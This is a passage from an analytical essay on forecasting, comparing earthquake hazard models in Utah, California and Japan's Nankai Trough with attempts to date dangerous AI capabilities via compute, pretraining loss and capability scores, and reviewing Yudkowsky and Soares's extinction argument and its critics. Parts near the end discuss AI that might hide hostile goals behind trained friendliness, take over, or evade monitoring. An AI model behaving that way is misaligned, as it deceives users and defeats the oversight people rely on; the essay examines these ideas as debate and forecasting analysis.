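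The error is larger for estimates of financial loss over short windows. Field, Milner and Porter (2025), in *Risk Implications of Poisson Assumptions and Declustering*, compared the chance of at least one loss above a given size across California, for windows from 24 hours to 50 years. The Poisson version overstated this chance by up to 32 percent, but the difference was negligible over 50 years. For total losses in a window, the Poisson version understated the chance of the very largest totals, because a large earthquake can set off others.

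Both tests measure accuracy against a simulation, and their results are averages or statewide totals. They don't show how far off the map is near a particular fault that has been quiet for a long time.

Wong and Thomas argue that the error is too large to ignore in such places. They calculated the hazard with and without the time since the last earthquake for three cities along the Wasatch fault in Utah, using an earlier working group's intervals and dates. Shaking here means the peak acceleration with a 2,475-year return period, as a fraction of gravity.

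| City | Mean interval (years) | Years since last earthquake, as of 2016 | Shaking, constant rate | Shaking, counting elapsed time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham City | 1,500 | 2,500 | 0.52 | 0.74 | +42% |
| Salt Lake City | 1,300 | 1,400 | 0.64 | 0.75 | +17% |
| Nephi | 1,100 | 300 | 0.57 | 0.33 | −42% |

For Brigham City, the renewal model raises the chance of an earthquake on the local segment over 50 years from about 3 percent to about 10 percent, equivalent to a constant rate of one every 500 years. If that is right, builders there have been working to a standard that is too low.

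The size of these differences depends partly on how Wong and Thomas weighted the models. For earthquakes that break a single segment, the working group had given the renewal model a weight of 80 percent and the constant-rate model 20 percent. Wong and Thomas raised the renewal model to 100 percent. Brigham City's long quiet period may mean that strain is unusually high, but it may also mean that the mean interval is longer than 1,500 years or that the fault is irregular. The zones around the Pacific that had been quiet longest turned out to be less active than the rest, which is a reason to hesitate before adding 42 percent.

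Their remedy is more cautious than their main figures. They would give both models some weight in the national map and revisit the weights with each edition. Where an earthquake is recent, as at Nephi, they would keep the constant rate, so the time since the last earthquake could raise a city's design level but never lower it. This biases the forecast upwards, but it's a reasonable policy for buildings if making them too weak is much worse than making them too strong.

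Wong and Thomas (2022) made the case again in *An Argument for Time-dependent National Seismic Hazard Maps*, presented at a conference session on the coming update of the national model. They named the San Andreas, Wasatch and Cascadia faults among those with good enough records for time-dependent estimates, but the update stayed time-independent.

Federal and state scientists calculated two earthquake hazard maps of California for the 30 years from 2006, one with a constant rate and one that counted the time since the last event on the best-studied faults. The maps differed by about 10 to 15 percent near those faults and were similar across most of the state. Counting the elapsed time raised the hazard along the southern San Andreas, where the last great earthquake was in 1857, and lowered it along the northern part, which broke in 1906. It also raised the 50-year chance of a magnitude 9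 earthquake on the Cascadia fault, off the Pacific Northwest coast, from about 10 percent to 14 percent. Earthquakes of that size happen there about every 500 years, and the last was in 1700. The scientists advised caution with the time-dependent map because experts agreed less about what should go into it.

Not knowing the date of the last earthquake doesn't fully justify a constant rate either. If a perfectly regular fault breaks every 100 years and a forecaster doesn't know when it last broke, the chance of an earthquake in the next 50 years is 50 percent, but the constant-rate formula gives 39 percent. Field and Jordan (2015) worked this out for realistic faults in *Time‐dependent renewal‐model probabilities when date of last earthquake is unknown*. They found that renewal probabilities are more than 10 percent higher than constant-rate ones once the forecast window is longer than about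 a fifth of the mean interval between earthquakes. For a fault that breaks every 1,000 years on average, a 50-year window is only a twentieth of the interval, so the choice of model hardly matters.

### Two probabilities for one earthquake

In Japan, people argued publicly over which model to use. One plate slides beneath another along the Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast, and the boundary between them breaks every century or two in an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The most recent were in 1944 and 1946. The government estimates that a magnitude 9 earthquake there could kill up to 298,000 people.

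The government's Earthquake Research Committee had put the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake within 30 years at about 80 percent. On 26 September 2025 it replaced that figure with two ranges, 60 to 90 percent or higher from one model and 20 to 50 percent from another.

The 80 percent figure had come from the time-predictable model, in which a smaller slip leads to a shorter wait. The evidence was the changing height of Murotsu port, on the island of Shikoku, which rises in each great earthquake and sinks in between. The port rose about 1.8 metres in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. It rose about 1.2 metres in 1854, and the next came about 90 years later. In 1946 it rose slightly less than in 1854, so the committee expected a wait of about 88 years, until around 2035.

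That pattern rests on two completed intervals, and the uplift heights are uncertain. Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), a set of official summary slides, traces the revision to a 2024 study that put error margins on the 1707 uplift. The committee went back to the old documents and now estimates the rise at 1.83 metres in 1707 and 1.13 metres in 1854, each with a standard deviation of about half a metre. The difference between the two is about as large as its own uncertainty. The full evaluation, Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025), attributes part of the uncertainty to doubt about which of two kinds of measuring pole an official used.

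The old time-predictable model also had a statistical weakness. It makes no allowance for random noise in the intervals between earthquakes, according to *Slip-size-dependent Brownian passage time model with slip-size uncertainties*, a conference abstract. The committee replaced it with a combination of the time-predictable and Brownian passage time models. The average wait is still proportional to the last uplift, but random disturbances can make the actual wait shorter or longer. With the new error margins, the average wait after 1946 was about 96 years. The committee ran 100,000 calculations with different plausible inputs and published the range containing 70 percent of the results as "60 to 90 percent or higher".

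The other model applies the ordinary Brownian passage time distribution to the dates of the six great earthquakes since 1361, without using data from the harbour. The intervals between those earthquakes average 117 years, and the model gives a probability of 20 to 50 percent. The committee uses this method for most other earthquakes off Japan's coasts. A constant rate, which the evaluation includes only for reference, would give about 20 percent.

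Kenji Satake, in the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026), recalls that the committee had already calculated a lower estimate in its 2013 evaluation. Using only the dates of past earthquakes, it got 6 to 30 percent, depending on which earthquakes it counted. The committee put those figures in the explanatory notes and only the higher ones in the main text. Critics asked whether it was exaggerating the danger by using a special model for this one earthquake, and members of parliament also raised the issue.

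Everyone involved agrees that the plates are storing strain and that the boundary will break again. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an account from Japan's science agency, reports that the revision involved no new sign of greater or lesser danger. But the two numbers differ because seismologists disagree about whether a smaller earthquake brings the next one sooner. The evaluation lists evidence against this idea. The harbour model implies that the port sinks by about 11 millimetres a year, but surveys find 5 to 7. At the surveyed rate, it would take roughly 150 to 200 years to undo the 1946 uplift, instead of 96. The committee cautions that the surveys cover only recent times and that other processes also move the ground.

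The disagreement matters more for some time windows than for others. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's official yearly update, *長期評価による地震発生確率値の更新について* (2026), gives these ranges for both models as of January 2026.

| Window | Harbour uplift and dates | Dates only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Near 0 to 40% | 0.2 to 10% |
| 20 years | 20 to 80% | 7 to 30% |
| 30 years | 60 to 90% or higher | 20 to 50% |
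| 40 years | 80 to 90% or higher | 40 to 70% |
| 50 years | About 90% or higher | 60 to 90% |
| 100 years | 90% or higher | 90% or higher |

Someone planning a sea wall to last a century gets the same answer from both columns. The ranges are furthest apart at 30 and 40 years, and the government has always publicised the 30-year window.

The committee said there was no scientific basis for ranking the two models, so it published both results. It strongly recommended that officials tell residents the danger category instead of a percentage. Both results fall in the top category, which starts at 26 percent, although the lower range begins below that. If officials had to give a number, the committee advised stressing the higher one, on the principle of acting when in doubt. This advice is about safety and does not imply that the higher number is more accurate. JST warns against merging the ranges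 into "20 to 90 percent", because they come from separate calculations.

Tokyo Weekender reported that Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the figures "extremely confusing". Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that a wider range would make people less careful. Officials in Wakayama prefecture worried about how residents would react, and those in Kochi prefecture expected to focus on the higher figure.

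The single number had misled people too. In January 2025 the official wording changed from "70 to 80 percent" to "about 80 percent", two days after an earthquake nearby, and the Japan Meteorological Agency's *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025) had to explain that the danger had not suddenly increased. The calculated chance had risen by about one percentage point because another year had passed, which was enough to change the rounded figure. In September the committee's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, said he could not tell when the earthquake would come. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025), he said it might be more than 30 years away or might come within a year.

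## Does the arrival of a new AI capability have a hazard rate?

Forecasters could treat dangerous AI capabilities the way seismologists treat earthquakes, by estimating a yearly chance instead of predicting a date, and then preparing. The argument for doing this has four premises.

1. The event repeats, so forecasters can estimate its rate from past cases.
2. The rate stays roughly constant.
3. Publishing a forecast does not change whether or when the event happens.
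4. The same standing precautions are worth having whatever the date.

The premise about precautions is more about decisions than forecasts, and it could hold even though the other premises mostly fail for AI.

### An event that happens only once

The arrival of a new AI capability has a hazard rate in the mathematical sense, because any probability distribution over dates implies one. That rate is hard to measure because a first arrival has no past intervals to average.

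If a capability has not yet appeared, the historical record gives only an upper limit on its hazard rate. If the rate is constant and nothing has happened in *n* years, a standard calculation puts it below about 3/*n* a year, with 95 percent confidence. Counting from the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field gives 70 years and a limit of about 0.04 a year. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives four years and a limit of 0.75. We can't tell from the record which starting point is right, and the longer count assumes that the computers of the 1970s were as likely to produce the capability as those of 2026.

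Forecasters could instead pool many different milestones, since AI often passes new ones, and check their methods against the results. But Sarma and colleagues warn that people who predict benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting distant, loosely defined events. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed.

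A hazard rate makes more sense for what happens after a capability arrives. If many people have an AI system that can help with cyberattacks, attacks will recur, and an insurer could count them.

### A rate that rises

Suppose the hazard rate for some capability is 2 percent a year today. The chance that it arrives within *T* years is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard added up over those years. If the rate stays constant, *H* is 0.02 × *T*. If it doubles each year, growing continuously, then

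*H* = 0.02 × (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2

Over five years, *H* is 0.10 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

| Hazard rate, starting at 2% a year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.5% | 18% | 35 |
| Doubles every two years | 24% | 83% | 7.4 |
| Doubles every year | 59% | Over 99% | 4.6 |

A forecaster who measured today's rate perfectly and assumed it would stay constant could therefore be wrong by a factor of six within five years. When the rate is growing quickly, errors in the starting rate matter much less, so most of the argument should be about growth. If the starting rate were 1 percent a year instead of 2, the 50 percent point would move from 35 years to 69 under a constant rate, but only from 4.6 years to 5.6 if the rate doubled every year.

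The causes of AI progress have been growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. AI also contributes to its own development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although more code does not mean proportionally more research progress.

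None of this shows that the hazard doubles every year. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Both speedups could be the same one-time gain from a new training method, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. If the hazard doubled only once, from 2 percent a year to 4, the five-year chance would be 18 percent instead of 59. That is still nearly twice what the constant-rate model gives.

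### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AI can affect the event they predict, whereas an earthquake forecast can change how people build but has no effect on the fault. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that they may also prompt regulation. They cite Moore's Law as a forecast that helped fulfil itself. It began as an observation about progress in computer chips, but the industry turned it into a shared schedule, and companies that fell behind schedule expected to lose to those that kept up.

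AI companies have also started to respond by moving toward slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a legal speed limit on AI-driven AI development among Amodei's proposals. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives figures for how much of its research AI performs, and cautions that these figures would probably shift if companies agreed to slow down.

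But the responses are hard to predict. KSL's news report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* covers METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, even as Amodei called for a slowdown.

If people react to a forecast, the forecaster has to allow for the reaction. Suppose the chance of a capability arriving by 2030 is 60 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing one makes people cautious enough to lower the chance by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast. Publishing 60 percent would then lower the chance to 30 percent, so the accurate forecast is 40 percent, because publishing it lowers the chance to 40 percent.

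Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate, because publishing it changes the chance of the event. Suppose governments act only on a forecast of 50 percent or more, and acting cuts the chance from 60 percent to 20 percent. Any forecast of 50 percent or more then lowers the chance to 20 percent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60 percent. The forecaster can still be accurate if she publishes two conditional forecasts, 60 percent without government action and 20 percent with it. Someone grading her in 2031 would check whether governments acted and score only the forecast that applied.

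### Counting progress instead of years

Forecasters would do better to measure the wait for a capability in units of AI progress, and convert it to years separately, than to assume a constant hazard rate. One candidate unit is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips now provide ten times the effective compute.

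Let *C*(*t*) be the effective compute of the most advanced model at time *t*, and suppose that a capability arrives as soon as this reaches some unknown level *C*\*. As long as *C*(*t*) never falls,

*P*(arrival by *t*) = *P*(*C*\* ≤ *C*(*t*))

The mechanism claim is about *C*\*, which is how much progress the capability needs, and why it needs that much. The timing claim is about *C*(*t*), which depends on chips, money, algorithms and policy.

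Suppose a forecaster thinks that *C*\* is between 10 and 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the capability arrives in one to three years. At half that speed it arrives in two to six years, so the window doubles from two years to four. She can therefore change her dates without changing her mind about what the capability requires. Her claim about *C*\* is wrong if effective compute passes 1,000 times today's level before the capability appears, whatever the year. If effective compute reaches that level five years later than she expected, but the capability appeared within her range, she was wrong only about the pace.

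The hazard rate splits in the same way:

hazard per year = (hazard per order of magnitude) × (orders of magnitude per year)

When progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard doubles too, even if nobody has learned anything new about the capability. If progress stops, the only remaining hazard is the chance that someone finds a new use for an existing model.

Replacing calendar time with another variable improves a forecast only if the event depends closely on that variable. At Parkfield, measuring the strain on the fault instead of counting years did not improve the earthquake forecast.

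### Can one number measure AI progress?

Training compute used to seem like a reasonable way to time the arrival of new AI capabilities. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators found it convenient because they could track the chips and energy a company was buying, and because scaling laws roughly predicted what a larger training run would produce.

By late 2026, training compute had become a poor measure of AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models,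 so one of the best models in the world can fall below the threshold. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable ones, may have used more.

Adjusting for algorithms is hard because an algorithm's value can depend on the scale at which it is used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique might make a training run 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Two researchers could measure the same technique at different scales and get different values for *C*(*t*).

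Another option is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It reflects hardware, data and algorithms together, so forecasters don't have to combine separate measures of each. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a shared measure of progress and published his company's figures. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's.

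Companies train models further after pretraining, mainly through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful answers. Loss does not capture the gains from this training. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
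| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Suppose some capability requires a score of 140. Then o1 has it, but GPT-4o lacks it despite having the same loss, and GPT-4.5 lacks it despite having a lower one. No value of *C*\* on the loss scale fits all four models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.5.

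The two measures also give different speeds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If a capability required a further drop of 0.05, it would take more than two years at the old speed and about four months at the new one. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), capability scores did not accelerate to match, so a forecaster who used loss to predict timing might expect the capability much too early.

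Even with a perfect clock, forecasters would not know *C*\*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. People can see in retrospect what each model could do at a given loss, but they can't tell from that at what loss the next capability will appear.

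A single number works reasonably well while companies keep using roughly the same recipe. If they change the mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the value of *C*\* on any one scale changes. A limit on loss would encourage companies to change that mix. Kaplan expects them to respond by applying heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further training of existing base models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. If a company then broke the limit, or regulators lifted it, *C*(*t*) could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still support the proposal because they think it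 would slow development and could lead to broader limits.

A composite capability score avoids some of this, since evaluators measure it after all training is finished. But an average can hide the skill that matters. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains. Loss also gives earlier warning, because a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan would therefore track loss alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI performs. That is sensible for companies watching their own progress, but it leaves a forecaster with several measures of progress that may conflict.

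Outsiders also can't read all of these clocks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

### How climate scientists separate the effect from the year

Climate scientists already publish forecasts in this form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reports many effects by *warming level*, the rise in average global temperature since the late 19th century. Its 2021 report on the physical science estimates that a heat extreme that used to occur about once a decade would occur 4.1 times a decade at 1.5°C of warming, 5.6 times at 2°C and 9.4 times at 4°C.

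The report estimates separately when the world would reach each level of warming. The world is very likely to cross 2°C between 2041 and 2060 with very high emissions, but unlikely to cross it this century with low emissions. A farmer who doubts the emissions scenarios can still use the estimates of what happens at 2°C. New climate policies change when the world would reach 2°C without changing how that much warming affects heatwaves.

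The method works because scientists agree on how to measure temperature, and because heat extremes depend mostly on how warm the world is rather than how it got there. Sea level is an exception because ice sheets and oceans respond slowly. The sea would keep rising for centuries after the temperature stopped rising, so the forecaster also needs to know how long the warming has lasted.

Training compute and loss are poor AI counterparts to temperature in climate forecasts, because systems with the same compute or loss can have very different abilities. Measured capabilities are a closer match. A forecaster can estimate what would follow if AI could troubleshoot virology experiments as well as a specialist, without predicting the year. But climate scientists can check their models against past warming, while forecasters have no past cases to check for a capability level that no AI system has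 reached. Partial versions of the capability and laboratory trials with current models help, but they don't guarantee that the effects will keep growing in the same way.

### What earthquakes still teach about AI dates

Although faults and AI systems behave very differently, one lesson from the failures in seismology is to distrust the word "overdue". If a forecaster is certain that *C*\* lies between 10 and 1,000 times today's level, and AI has passed the 100-fold mark without the capability appearing, she must conclude that it will arrive within the next tenfold increase. That conclusion depends on her upper limit being right. Suppose she had instead spread 80 percent of her probability evenly over the two orders of magnitude and kept 20 percent for anything higher. At the 100-fold mark, 40 of the remaining 60 points would lie inside the range, so the chance of arrival within the next tenfold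 increase would be 67 percent. Her confidence in the original range should therefore have dropped from 80 percent to 67, even though AI had moved closer to its upper limit. The Parkfield forecasters had no equivalent of the 20 percent, because their model ruled out late earthquakes.

Small samples are also as much a problem for AI as they were for Parkfield. OpenAI's published loss curve has 13 models, and its steep part depends on those released since February 2026. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from four to ten times. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI concedes its test set was small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. The data are good evidence that something changed, but a poor basis for calculating a date several years away.

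Finally, errors in the two parts of the forecast compound. Suppose *C*\* is between 10 and 1,000 times today's level, and progress is between half an order of magnitude and one order of magnitude a year. The capability would then arrive in one to six years. A forecaster who fixes the pace and publishes only the range that comes from *C*\* will report a window of two years at the fastest pace or four at the slowest, when her assumptions give five. She would also need to leave some probability outside the five-year window, in case the capability depends on something that effective compute doesn't measure.

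## Predicting the event while refusing to name the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predict an AI catastrophe but decline to say when it will come. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. *Book Review*, a long online review, quotes passages in which they distinguish *easy calls*, predictions that someone with enough background knowledge can make confidently, from *hard calls*, which nobody can make reliably. They think it is an easy call that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it soon, but that predicting when someone will build it is a hard call.

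Yudkowsky and Soares take the physicist Leo Szilard as their model. In 1933 he was the first person to realise that nuclear chain reactions were possible, according to *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?* on the book's website. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. They point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that he could not have added that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years, though that would have been very useful to know.

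In the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, Leo Szilard called a chain reaction in uranium almost certain "in the immediate future" and treated bombs as a less certain consequence. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the chain reaction in December 1942. Szilard gave no date for the weapon, but his rough date for the step before it gave Roosevelt some reason to act in 1939 rather than in 1950.

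### Why an outcome might be easier to foresee than its date

In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes two everyday comparisons that the book uses in its argument about AI. Anyone can predict that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up. We can also predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go.

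1. Many different routes lead to superintelligence.
2. The date depends on which route people take and how much computing power and knowledge it needs, and nobody knows either.
3. A forecaster can therefore be much more confident that superintelligence will arrive than that it will arrive by any particular year.

The conclusion is partly true by definition, since nothing is more likely to happen by 2040 than to happen at all. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that arrival is almost certain even though the date is very uncertain. That requires many routes that don't all fail for the same reason. If ten independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that something blocks all ten, such as a lasting worldwide ban, the chance drops to 78 percent.

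Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives the fullest defence of the premise about dates. The essay is an imagined debate with people who have calculated AGI's date by comparing computers with brains or evolution, including the funder Open Philanthropy. He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, which rises over time, and how much AGI needs, which falls as researchers learn more about how to build AI. At some point there will be enough computing power to build AGI, but people know how to project only the amount available, not the amount needed.

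Suppose today's computers fall short of what AGI needs by a factor of between ten and a trillion, and this gap shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 30 each year. It would then close in anywhere from eight months to 25 years. AGI is certain to arrive only if the gap keeps shrinking until it closes.

The essay's best evidence is a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010 and that human-level AI would follow at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. Moravec had predicted computing power, the measurable input, almost perfectly, but this helped him very little in predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

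One commenter under the essay disagrees with it about how much the unknown factors matter. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few, so the commenter thinks a forecaster who tracks computing power is tracking the largest source of change. If that is right, the date is uncertain, but forecasters have some hope of estimating it.

The comparisons with ice and lotteries are weaker than they look. A physicist can estimate how many minutes the ice will take to melt, so its path is unpredictable but its timing is not. People can call a lottery ticket a loser because they know how few tickets win, but nobody has counted the routes to superintelligence or measured how many of them work. Quirk also objects that the physics comparison implies a confidence close to that of a natural law. The book concedes that even easy predictions can fail. In 1972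 the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived the mid-air break-up of her plane, though anyone would have predicted her death.

### "Someone will build it" and "it will kill everyone"

The book's title states a conditional claim, which could be true even if nobody ever built superintelligence. People who discuss the book often combine this claim with a separate prediction that someone will build it. The chance of catastrophe from superintelligence is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. If the first is 95 percent and the second is 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe is about 48 percent.

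The evidence that AGI will be built is different from the evidence that it would be harmful. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky expects AGI eventually because people keep trying to build it, they make progress, and human brains show that the problem has a solution. When AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, that was more evidence of progress, but it had no bearing on whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone. A chatbot that threatens its users is evidence of how well companies control their models' behaviour, but not of whether anyone can build a model smarter than every human.

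In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why superintelligence would be dangerous without explaining why anyone will be able to build it. He compares this to lecturing bioethicists on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. Newport wants a realistic, specific route to superintelligence. Someone who believes there are many routes can predict that superintelligence will come eventually without naming one, but needs to name one to predict that it will come soon.

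Lawfare's review says the case that AI would cause human extinction depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give AI the goals we intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Quirk accepts that AI will eventually exceed human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat us, but he is less persuaded that it would choose to. He thinks nobody should build one, whether the chance of that is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

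The conditional claim also implicitly refers to time. Yudkowsky and Soares mean superintelligence built "anytime soon", with techniques and understanding like today's. If researchers spent fifty years learning to control the goals of AI systems and only then built superintelligence, the claim wouldn't cover it. So the forecast of extinction also depends on the claim that superintelligence will arrive before reliable ways to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to prevent this with an international agreement to stop advancing AI, so even "someone will build it" is a prediction about what happens if nobody intervenes.

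### Forecasts that came true and forecasts still waiting

According to the book, one kind of easy call is to notice that physics allows something and predict that someone will eventually do it. Such predictions have come true for some technologies but not, or not yet, for others.

| Forecast | Why it looked possible | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds fly | Wright brothers flew in 1903 |
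| Nuclear weapons | Chain reactions release vast energy | First test in 1945 |
| Fusion power stations | The Sun runs on fusion | None, after some seventy years of promises |
| Cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting fallout | Ordinary nuclear physics | Nobody ever built one |

Yudkowsky uses the examples of flight and nuclear weapons, which show that people can foresee a technology while having no idea when it will arrive. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew just over two months later.

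Fusion is a less encouraging example. The Sun proves that fusion is possible, much as the brain proves that general intelligence is possible, and governments have funded fusion research for decades. Physicists who said in the 1950s that fusion power would come eventually may still be right, but a government that relied on their forecast to plan its electricity supply would have run short of power.

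The cobalt bomb was Szilard's idea too. He popularised it in 1950, according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, and caused widespread fear that a war would irradiate the whole Earth. A country could probably have made one, but none did. A prediction that someone will eventually build a technology should therefore rest on a motive as well as physical possibility. The motive is clearer for superintelligence than for cobalt bombs, because several rich companies are openly trying to build it.

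Four cases can't establish a success rate, and a longer list might not help, because an undated forecast has only two possible grades, "came true" and "not yet". Anyone who collects undated forecasts will find successes and pending cases but no failures, even if most of the pending ones were worthless. Citing Szilard and the Wrights while leaving out fusion makes this bias worse.

Forecasts of what a technology will do to us have a worse record than forecasts that it will exist. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. His claim was conditional on a war and gave no date. War began in 1939, and air forces bombed cities as he expected, but European civilisation survived. Palladium describes similar warnings about nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution and running out of resources. It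 also finds that before the Second World War people mostly feared an unknown weapon at an unknown date, whereas afterwards they feared a particular technology within their own lifetimes.

The list justifies caution about any new prediction of doom, but little more. Only a civilisation that survived could write it. Some of the warnings may have helped to prevent the harm they described, since most wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution in the 1970s. And none of these technologies could make its own plans, so their record is weak evidence about one that can.

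### The objection that nobody can test it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have no testable theory. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the argument, since critics say their work will destroy the world.

They ask for a theory that makes correct predictions about today's AI, not for evidence that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

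Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training data, and rarely catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly whatever goes on inside them. Barnett and colleagues reply that by the same reasoning, you could suspect that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would make them behave well, and then said that their theory had been compatible with both.

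Barnett and colleagues also dispute the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, while training adjusts every parameter of an AI model directly, so its results should be more predictable. They also reject the claim that humanity gets only one try. They expect AI to spend a long time at an intermediate level of power, like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, while people find and fix problems.

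S.K., a commenter who answered the essay point by point, replied that no current model could survive without humans or take over, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* wrote that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in experiments, sceptics call the experiments artificial. Another thought it didn't matter whether AI's goals are "alien", because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

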